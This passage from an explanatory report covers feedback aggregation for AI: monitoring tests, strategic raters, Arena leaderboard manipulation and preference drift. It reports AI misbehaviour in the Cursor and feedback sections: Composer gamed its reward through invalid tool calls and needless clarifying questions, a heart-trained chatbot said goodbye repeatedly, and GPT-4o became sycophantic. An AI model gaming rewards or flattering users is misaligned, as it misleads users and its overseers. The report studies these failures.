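A modest increase in β makes the test far slower because it shrinks the gap between the group's actual share and the tested level. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which their method allows without extra risk of a false alarm.

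The exact Z-test was slower throughout. At 1.2 it needed 1,065 to 2,002 reports, and at 1.8, with the first pattern of reporting, it raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of 100 trials. The approximate version needed only 60 to 85 reports at 1.2, but it was less reliable. In one setting, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of 1.05, so they were hardly worse off than anyone else. For the betting test, the average was between 1.65 and 1.98 in every setting.

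These results are better than the theory guarantees. Under the third pattern, one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per case of harm as the average. To guarantee a relative risk of 1.2 for every flagged group, the developer would have had to test for over-representation by a factor of 1.2 × 2.7 = 3.24, well above any level in the table. The test still found groups with a high risk, but a developer without a record of the true harm could not have known this.

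The test would be harder to apply to a chatbot than to vaccines or lending. Myocarditis has a medical definition, and lenders record whom they refuse, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. The test also requires each group's share of the users, but a chatbot company may not know its users' age or ethnicity, and outsiders know even less. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, still argue for collecting the public's reports on AI systems. The vaccine example partly supports them, because even a rough reporting system can give an early warning, which investigators can then check by other means.

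### Watching several streams at once

A company may want to monitor many streams together, such as one for each language its chatbot supports. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares methods of combining the evidence to learn whether anything is wrong in any stream. In each method, a tester places bets like those above.

Suppose there are ten streams and the permitted risk of a false alarm is 5%. The standard method raises an alarm when the money in any one stream reaches 10/0.05 = 200. One alternative raises it when the average of the ten amounts reaches 1/0.05 = 20, and another when their product reaches 20.

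- If every stream has a slight problem and each amount has grown to 1.5, the product is about 58 and raises an alarm. The largest amount and the average are both only 1.5.
- If one stream has a serious problem and its amount has reached 200, while the other nine have fallen to 0.5, the product is only 0.4. The average is just over 20, so it raises an alarm, as does the standard method.

Bharti and colleagues construct a test that balances these strengths. When few streams have a problem, its expected delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of streams, as the standard method's does. When many do, the delay shrinks in proportion to the number of streams. Multiplying the amounts requires the streams to be independent, so it would not suit the overlapping groups of Dai and colleagues. An alarm about the system as a whole also does not identify the stream at fault. *Pooling Sequential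 Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) addresses that problem for independent streams.

All of these methods require a list of groups or streams at the start. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) describes a similar monitor for harm to each group and notes that its guarantee does not cover groups missing from the list. Zhou and colleagues relax this requirement for audits of generative AI. Their auditor can choose which kind of case to examine next based on earlier results, and can sometimes reach a sound conclusion after as few as 20 cases. Finding a failure this way proves that the system has a weak spot, but passing the audit shows that the system is reliable only if the auditor was good enough to find any failure that existed.

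The limits on false alarms also depend on the data, because most of these tests assume that observations are independent and come from a stable source. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured what can happen when real data break a related assumption, that the order of the observations carries no information. Their monitor for changes in streams of forecasts gave a false alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data that met the assumption. On real streams to which they had added no fault, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs.

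Reports from the public are unlikely to be independent either. A news story about one group's bad experiences may prompt others in that group to report theirs, so the group's share of reports would jump even if the rate of harm stayed the same. Han and Qu recommend testing such monitors on data with no real change before relying on their alarms. For a reporting system, the developer could run the test on reports from a past period in which a separate investigation found no unequal harm, and count how many groups it flags.

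## Raters and developers who try to steer the result

Reweighting corrects for who takes part, but it assumes that raters say what they think. Raters who misreport strategically give false judgments to bring the final result closer to what they want. In the running example, a member of group 2 who votes for y over x honestly disagrees with the majority, whereas a member of group 1 who prefers y to z but votes for z is misreporting. Saboteurs also give false judgments, but they want to damage the model or serve some outside purpose.

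A developer can sometimes make strategic raters honest by changing the aggregation rule so that lying doesn't help them. Saboteurs will lie under any rule, so the developer can only limit the damage they do.

Pooling gives group 1 an incentive to lie. With honest votes, y has a Borda score of 0.725 and beats x, which has 0.55. If everyone in group 1 claims to prefer z to y, the score of y falls to 0.45 and x wins. Slightly less than two-thirds of group 1 lying would be enough. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that choose the Condorcet winner. That removes the incentive here, because x would already win with honest votes, but false votes can still help those who cast them when majority preferences form a cycle.

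Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a case where standard training does better. If raters can misstate which answer they prefer but not how reliably they prefer it, training approaches a strategyproof rule, under which no rater gains by misreporting. In their model, the policy's overall impact is a weighted average of the impacts each rater's choices would have alone. This result doesn't help in the running example, where group 1 cares about which single answer comes first.

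### Why a median resists exaggeration

Suppose five raters say how cautious a model should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. The average is 5.4. If the rater who wants 8 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5.8, which is closer to what that rater wants. The median is 5 either way. That rater could change the median only by reporting a number below 5, which would move it further from 8.

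The median also limits sabotage, because a rater who changes one report can move it no further than a neighbouring value, here 4 or 7.

This protection depends on having a single scale. Suppose instead that three raters care about both humour and detail, and the developer takes the median of their weights for each quality.

| | Weight on humour | Weight on detail |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 10 | 2 |
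| Rater B | 1 | 10 |
| Rater C | 2 | −10 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |

The model can give an answer with 2 units of humour and 2 of detail, or one with 3 units of humour and no detail. The median weights give the first answer 8 points and the second 6, so the first wins. Rater A prefers the second, scoring it 30 and the first 24. If A falsely reports a weight of −10 on detail, the median weight on detail falls to −10 and the second answer wins.

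A gains by lying because each answer has a fixed mix of humour and detail. If the model could also give an answer with 3 units of humour and 2 of detail, honest reports would lead to that answer, and A would like it better than either of the others.

Repeated decisions give raters other ways to steer the result. Hao and Duan argue that raters who want lasting influence may report whatever they expect the median to be. Raters can also trade votes. Suppose A badly wants one proposal to pass, B badly wants another to pass, and each mildly opposes the other's. A third rater opposes both. If all three vote honestly, both proposals fail. If A and B vote for each other's proposals, both pass and each of them is happier overall, yet no single vote would look suspicious.

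### What one rater can do to a trained model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about what the final model does. Each of k raters compares n pairs of answers that the developer has chosen. A rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward. Raters can exaggerate their preferences by choosing too consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who always picks the funnier answer appears to care more about humour than someone who picks it 60% of the time.

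A rater can gain by lying to a method that estimates each rater's weights and maximises the sum of their rewards. In one example, rater 1 cares only about one feature and rater 2 only about another. Answer a has 1/2 of each feature, while answer b has 3/4 of the first and none of the second. If both raters report honestly, the method selects a and rater 1 gets a reward of 1/2. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, the method selects b and rater 1 gets 3/4. A rater can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, by pretending to be worse off than they are.

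One liar can do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which all the other raters want one answer and a single rater slightly prefers another, which also has a feature nobody cares about. The lone rater claims to care enormously about that feature, so the second answer is chosen and nearly all the achievable reward is lost. The example relies on letting one person report a preference as strong as everyone else's combined, so a cap on each rater's influence would prevent this particular failure.

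### The price of complete honesty

A developer might want a rule for combining feedback that gives raters no reason to lie, whatever their preferences are. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such rule can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case, where k is the number of raters.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, published in the 1970s. Under it, if a voting rule can select at least three answers and never rewards lying, one fixed voter decides every result. Randomness helps only a little, because the rule must then be a lottery over rules that each follow one voter or choose between two fixed answers.

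Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Following any one rater produces a total reward of about 1, while the shared second choice would produce 9.9. If there are many possible answers, a rule that can only choose between two fixed answers will usually miss the shared choice too.

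The result describes the worst case, and the loss is often much smaller. In the running example, following a randomly selected rater gives x 55% of the time and y 45% of the time, which many people would consider fair. Still, the result means that a developer who wants both honest raters and good compromises has to assume something about what raters want, or accept that raters will sometimes gain a little by lying.

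### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues do both. Their method has four steps.

1. Estimate each rater's weights on the features from that rater's comparisons.
2. Work out which other weights would also be consistent with those comparisons.
3. Take the median across raters for each feature, using every combination of plausible weights.
4. Score each policy by the worst of these medians, and choose the policy with the best worst-case score.

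For example, suppose the plausible weights on length are 0.1 to 0.5 for one rater, −0.2 to 0.2 for a second and −0.9 to −0.3 for a third. The median could then be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Since either long or short answers might be unwelcome, the method chooses a neutral length.

If the developer knew every rater's weights exactly, honesty would be each rater's best strategy. With limited data, an estimation error can change which rater is the median, so a lie may occasionally help. The possible gain is at most proportional to

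κ × √((d + ln(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and κ measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover the policies the model might end up with. Halving the limit takes about four times as many comparisons from each rater. The comparisons have to cover bad policies as well as good ones, because a lie could push the model towards any of them.

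These conditions are hard to meet. Rewards must be weighted sums of known features, and the model must be able to produce every combination of features within fixed ranges, which rules out the bundling problem above. Each rater must also supply many comparisons. With 50 features and 67 comparisons per rater, the median number in the Community Alignment dataset, √(d/n) is still 0.86.

The method's limit on lost reward has two parts. One shrinks as the number of raters, k, grows. The other is proportional to k/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from each rater, so going from 10 raters to 100 would require about 100 times as many comparisons from each rater to keep this part from growing.

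The first part also depends on the median weight approaching the average as more raters join. It does if opinions are spread symmetrically, but it may not otherwise. If 55% of raters put a weight of 0.1 on length and 45% put −1, the median is 0.1 and the average is about −0.4. The gap will remain however many raters join, and the method will keep choosing long answers even though short ones would give a higher average reward. The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly raters feel, so it also ignores strong preferences that raters report honestly.

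### Paying raters to be honest

Another approach lets the aggregation rule count how strongly raters feel, and uses money to discourage lying. Hao and Duan place the 2024 proposal by Chanwoo Park and colleagues in this group. Many such schemes build on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes others.

Suppose rater A values getting x instead of y at $5, while B and C value getting y instead of x at $3 and $1. If everyone reports honestly, x wins by $5 to $4. Without A, the other two would have got y, so A pays their loss of $4. If B instead claims to value y at $5, y wins by $6 to $5. B then has to pay $4, which is A's loss of $5 minus C's gain of $1. Since y is worth only $3 to B, lying leaves B $1 worse off.

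The scheme assumes that raters can express their preferences in money, will accept charges, and don't collude. B and C could collude by both claiming that y is worth $10. Then y wins and neither pays, because either claim alone would have been enough. The scheme also gives more influence to people with more money. Hao and Duan object that billing is complicated and that these schemes assume a single round of feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider payments impractical in many real applications.

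Other schemes pay raters according to how their reports compare with other raters' reports. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such payments can elicit honest opinions when no right answer is observable. But paying raters to agree with another randomly chosen rater would encourage group 2 to vote for x, since 55% of the others do. The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks raters to predict how others will answer and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. It assumes that people with different tastes make systematically different predictions, and that raters care more about the payment than about the model. Neither kind of payment would deter a company that stands to gain far more from a result it prefers than from any bonus.

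### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

The public leaderboard Arena faces all these problems. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Most voters are unpaid strangers, while the companies being ranked have a lot at stake.

Arena first used Elo updating, but now fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together. A tie counts as half a win for each side (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*). Arena then converts the results to a chess-style scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

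According to the October 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each public model usually has the same chance of appearing, with adjustments to protect the leaderboard and improve the user experience. In the April 2026 rules, one example of an adjustment was showing new and leading models more often. Every contest must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of contests must be between two public models. Arena reweights the votes so that these choices don't bias the scores. Reweighting can correct for how often two models meet, but not for who chooses to vote.

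The top models have very similar scores. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by a Chinese technology site, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the standings for 16–22 November with 1,527 points, followed by two other Gemini 4 models with 1,520 and 1,513, and Meta's Muse Wonder with 1,511. A seven-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader about 51% of the time. The seventh to tenth places were only two points apart. In early September, IT之家 had reported a two-point gap between the top two models, with margins of error of 5 and 4 points.

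### Private tests and unequal data

A developer can gain an advantage without faking votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million contests and 243 models on Chatbot Arena, and found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they released. Over three months shortly before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the site, Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

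Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models on Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of another model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena, so they had a stake in the outcome as well as access to the system.

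LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the difference between the identical copies' scores to noise, because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the best score is exploiting that noise.

The size of the advantage is more doubtful. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the spread of the simulated scores was arbitrary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate, since a score has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes, and the best of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points too high. LMArena added that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. But 11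 points is more than the gap between fourth and seventh place in November 2026, and a company gets most of its publicity when a model first appears.

LMArena also argued that private tests benefit users by helping companies find their best models. This is a fair defence if the versions really differ and the best one reaches the public. In April 2025, however, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to optimise for human preference.

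Private tests give developers data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. LMArena replied that open models had 40.9% of the votes and that the critics had counted only 8.8%. That 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the 29.7% brings the total to 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure.

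Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. The model's win rate on a related test was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. LMArena pointed out that this test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to answer Arena-style prompts better, but weak evidence of how much its Arena score would rise.

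### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score, limit the number of private versions, and disclose which models it removes. They had found that 205 models quietly stopped appearing, while the official list of removed models named only 47.

Arena has adopted some of this. It now keeps a public list of retired models. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 labelled a score "provisional" only if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. By October 2026, Arena marked any score from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived after release. Companies that show a model on Arena before its official release must confirm in writing that they will release the same model, and Arena removes it if they don't.

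The central complaint still stands, because companies may test several versions, with no fixed limit, withdraw them, and receive the results privately. Arena also shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models, so companies that test more still learn more. The preliminary label is a sensible compromise because it lets new votes correct a lucky score, but it doesn't show how many other versions the company tried.

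### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Removing two of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena changed which version of GPT-4 came first. In both, the second-place version had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. In a Bradley–Terry fit, an almost impossible loss moves a score about twice as much as a loss in an even contest.

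The researchers deliberately searched for the worst case, and close contests elsewhere are fragile too. In their NBA data, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. The finding means that first place is often weak evidence of which model people prefer, though it doesn't suggest that anyone rigged the votes. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, was much less fragile, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

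A coordinated group can also deliberately manipulate the rankings by favouring one model or voting against its rivals whenever they appear. Hiding the models' names is meant to prevent this, but Huang and colleagues cite research in which attackers could often tell which model had written an answer. They also cite an estimate that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that an attack took roughly a thousand votes in an offline simulation without adequate defences. Its researchers worked with Arena's developers on protections that make an attack substantially more expensive.

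Careless votes can also distort rankings. In another study that Huang and colleagues cite, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### Defences and the people they exclude

Identity checks make it harder for one person to vote through many accounts. But they may put off people who want to ask about their health or politics anonymously, and they don't stop real people from coordinating their votes. Limits on how much one person can vote seem fairer, because they apply equally to every opinion. They also help keep enthusiastic raters from supplying most of the data.

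Filtering out unusual votes is riskier. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns in September 2025, on the grounds that their votes were arbitrary. Since January 2026 it has also applied its other filters more consistently, including one for conversations that reveal a model's identity. The changelog doesn't report how many sincere voters the anomaly filter removes.

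A filter that removes cheating voters could also remove many honest ones, even if it is accurate. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 voters are cheating, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly removing 2% of honest voters. It removes 900 cheats and 1,980 honest voters. If those honest voters all belong to a group of 5,000 who prefer unusually blunt answers, the filter removes about 40% of that group.

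*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes checking whether users prefer a model known to be stronger over a weaker one, then filtering or weighting their votes accordingly. This should identify people who click at random, but it would also penalise someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style, because "stronger" already reflects other people's judgments. Using questions with checkable answers would reduce this problem. Similarly, an AI judge considered the two votes that decided first place in the GPT-4 example atypical, but they may still have been honest.

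A better filter would rely on behaviour that has little to do with taste, such as coordinated activity across many accounts. Before deleting anything, the operator could compare the flagged votes with the rest on prompts where opinion is divided. If the flagged votes strongly favour one style, the filter may be removing a minority's opinion along with the cheating. Limiting the weight of suspicious votes, instead of deleting them, would reduce the harm from such mistakes.

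Asking for more detailed feedback has a similar trade-off. Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, which could make rankings more stable if voters answer honestly. But a company's supporters would have an incentive to claim complete confidence even when they were unsure.

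## Changing values and feedback loops

A rater's honest vote can become outdated if their preferences change, and sometimes the model they are judging causes that change.

### Four causes of change

Suppose the model gives x three times out of four and y the rest of the time, and each group in the running example approves only of its favourite. The approval rate is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 45% = 52.5%. A few months later it is 55%. Any of these changes could explain the rise:

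- Different raters arrived. More people who like short answers signed up, and group 1 now makes up 60% of the raters.
- The same raters changed their minds. Some members of group 2 started reading answers on their phones and now want them short.
- The model changed what raters see. It now always gives x, while the raters and their tastes are the same as before.
- The model changed what raters want. After months of mostly short answers, some members of group 2 have come to prefer them.

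A developer can separate these causes by keeping a fixed set of answer pairs and asking some of the same people to judge them every few months. If their choices shift, they have changed their minds. If only newcomers choose differently, the pool of raters has changed. If nobody's choices shift but approval of the model still rises, the model's answers have changed. To find out whether the model changed people's minds, the developer needs to keep randomly chosen users on an older model for several months. If they then judge the fixed pairs differently from everyone else, the newer model probably caused the difference.

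Without such preparation, the causes are hard to separate afterwards. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. In a sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues leave the cause open. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before the sharp rise, but different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. High-risk subjects also became more common, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate rose within those subjects too.

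### How much to forget

Developers can respond to changing values by dropping old votes or giving them less weight. Suppose support for x over y falls steadily from 55% to 45% over 1,000 votes. The expected average of all the votes is 50%, which is 5 points above the current level. The expected average of the last 100 votes is about 45.5%, but with so few votes the standard error is 5 points, so the developer could easily get 41% or 50%.

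A longer window of recent votes reduces chance error but includes more outdated votes. The errors in the table are in percentage points.

| Most recent votes counted | Expected reading | Error from outdated votes | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.5% | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 370 | 46.9% | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 5.0 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

A window of about 370 votes gives the smallest total error here. If support fell twice as fast, the best window would be about 230 votes. In practice, the developer has to estimate how fast support is changing from the same noisy votes.

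A developer can also discount old votes gradually. Multiplying the weight of every old vote by 0.99 whenever a new one arrives gives a result about as noisy and outdated as using only the latest 200 votes. Elo-style updates also reduce the influence of old votes gradually, and the urn process keeps no record of past votes beyond the urn's current contents.

A short window hurts small groups most. If a group makes up 2% of the raters, the last 100 votes include two of its votes on average, and none 13% of the time. Forgetting old votes is also the wrong remedy for some kinds of change. If members of group 1 have merely stopped volunteering feedback, the developer should reweight the votes, because dropping the old ones would discard good evidence of what group 1 wants.

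### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) applies a sliding window to people's values. Freedman asks us to imagine that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI had succeeded at once and given their system the values of their time. People would now find those values repressive, and widespread use of the system would have held back moral change.

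Retraining a model from scratch whenever values shift is expensive. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) earlier proposed training several policies in advance and choosing among them as preferences change. Freedman's three-stage method instead keeps one language model and updates the panel that chooses among its answers.

1. **Learn shared components.** From a large set of comparisons linked to raters, the developer learns a few scoring functions, which might correspond to qualities such as brevity or caution. Each rater also gets a weight on each component. A rater's personal reward model is the weighted sum.
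2. **Hold a vote.** The language model writes several candidate answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, because adding a near-duplicate answer does not change its result.
3. **Update the jury.** At regular intervals, new participants answer a small selection of the original questions. The components stay fixed, so the developer only has to estimate each newcomer's weights. Freedman cites evidence that ten comparisons per person can be enough.

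With a sliding window, the jury consists of the N people recruited in each of the last ω intervals, and older jurors leave. Freedman proves that the distance between the jury's values and the current population's is at most

estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

Estimation error comes from getting individual jurors' weights wrong, and sampling error comes from having a limited number of jurors. The last term measures how outdated the jury is, where δ is the furthest the population's values can move in one interval. Jurors recruited j intervals ago are out of date by at most jδ. These limits range from 0 to (ω − 1)δ, and their average is (ω − 1)δ/2. The same formula gives the half-point error of the 100-vote window above, where δ is 0.01 points per vote.

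A longer window reduces sampling error by adding jurors, but only slowly. At the rate Freedman expects, halving the sampling-error part of the bound with six components would take about 32 times as many jurors.

The bound represents each person's values by the closest match that the original components allow. If people begin to care about something new, such as whether an answer names its sources, the jury may miss the change while the measured error stays small. Freedman's model of change also deliberately doesn't distinguish new people from people who have changed their minds, so it can't show whether an AI system caused the change.

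Freedman tested the method on simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each rater weighted six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The 16th-century group, for example, was 75% traditionalists, who put heavy weight on authority and purity, and 25% reformists. After 20 comparisons per rater, the estimated reward models ordered 86–91% of answer pairs the same way as the true ones.

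Juries of 30 then chose among answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Juries from a single century picked the same winner under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, but juries drawn from all three centuries did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the mixed juries usually chose the 16th-century favourite under plurality and instant-runoff voting, and the 20th-century favourite under Borda and Copeland. The voting rule may therefore matter more when a long window puts people with very different values on the same jury.

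The test is weak evidence that the method would track real changes in opinion. Freedman wrote the values of each century by hand and supplied the six components rather than learning them, so the differences between centuries were built in. The experiment also compared whole centuries instead of using the sliding window. Freedman plans to use historical polls, which would be a much better test.

### Cursor trains on what programmers do

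Freedman's new jurors answer old questions, so the current model doesn't affect what they judge. Cursor instead trains on users' responses to what its models have just written. SpaceX had renamed Cursor's product Grok Build by December 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

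0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on other things, such as the size of the suggestion.

This reward is an aggregation rule, although Cursor doesn't describe it as one. If the model can't tell users apart, it earns the most reward by showing everyone a suggestion that 30% want and never showing one that 20% want. If every response counts equally, a programmer who sees 1,000 suggestions a day has 100 times as much influence as one who sees ten.

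The training method needs responses to the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects the next batch of data within two hours. It has plenty of data because it handles over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

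Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. According to Jackson and colleagues, each cycle starts with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from interactions with the current version. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it, all in about five hours.

Cursor evaluated the result with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. The first two figures measure the same kind of behaviour that the training rewards, and a programmer may keep an edit only because they haven't yet noticed a bug in it.

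Composer also learned ways to get a better reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. The model could therefore avoid a negative reward by making an invalid request on a task it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

In the other case, Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This was harder to spot because clarifying questions are often helpful. Suppose a kept edit has a reward of 1, a rejected edit −1, and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking a question is better, however clear the request was. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

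Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because users who want to get something done will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. But both tricks worked because the reward didn't capture that. Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring the model's behaviour, so users' reactions alone may not be enough protection.

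### Hearts, thumbs and flattery

Programmers eventually find out whether their code works. People may have no such check on what an AI tells them in conversation, so it can go longer pleasing them without helping them.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on heart reactions. They built a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart, and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

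| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Its average helpfulness score also fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the version with the lower weight.

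The reward model predicted hearts well. In earlier A/B tests of ten models, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with actual changes in heart reactions. But hearts were a poor measure of what most people wanted. Users gave them to only about 0.1% of messages, often in conversations where they treated the chatbot as a companion. The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, and to get them Meta changed the tone for everyone who received that version.

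OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

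For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores the candid answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.8. The model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and the optimisation strength β is 10.

| Weight on thumbs | Lead of the candid answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 2% |
| 30% | 0.19 | 13% |
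| 50% | 0.05 | 38% |

The combined reward is still higher for the candid answer in every row, but flattery becomes far more common. A developer who checked only which answer scored higher would see no problem.

OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

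OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured flattery. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model, but this was weak evidence because such tests relied partly on thumbs ratings and so shared the bias of the training signal. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

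OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on 25 April. By 27 April it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. It promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

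These are sensible changes, but long-term satisfaction is hard to measure and may also mislead. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement and acted on them still held those beliefs, so a survey might well have found them satisfied in the long term. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

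### When the model can change the preferences it is judged by

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that there may be no neutral way to judge a system that can change what people want. In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first Bob strongly objects and would score this −100. If the system does it anyway, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each further instance +100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives in each round will convert him.

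Using only Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system started, it would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Serving people's original preferences can also turn them against those preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

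They compare eight standards and find a weakness in each.

| Standard | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | those the person has at each moment | rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | those the person ends up with | ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | those the person started with | can prevent people from changing their minds |
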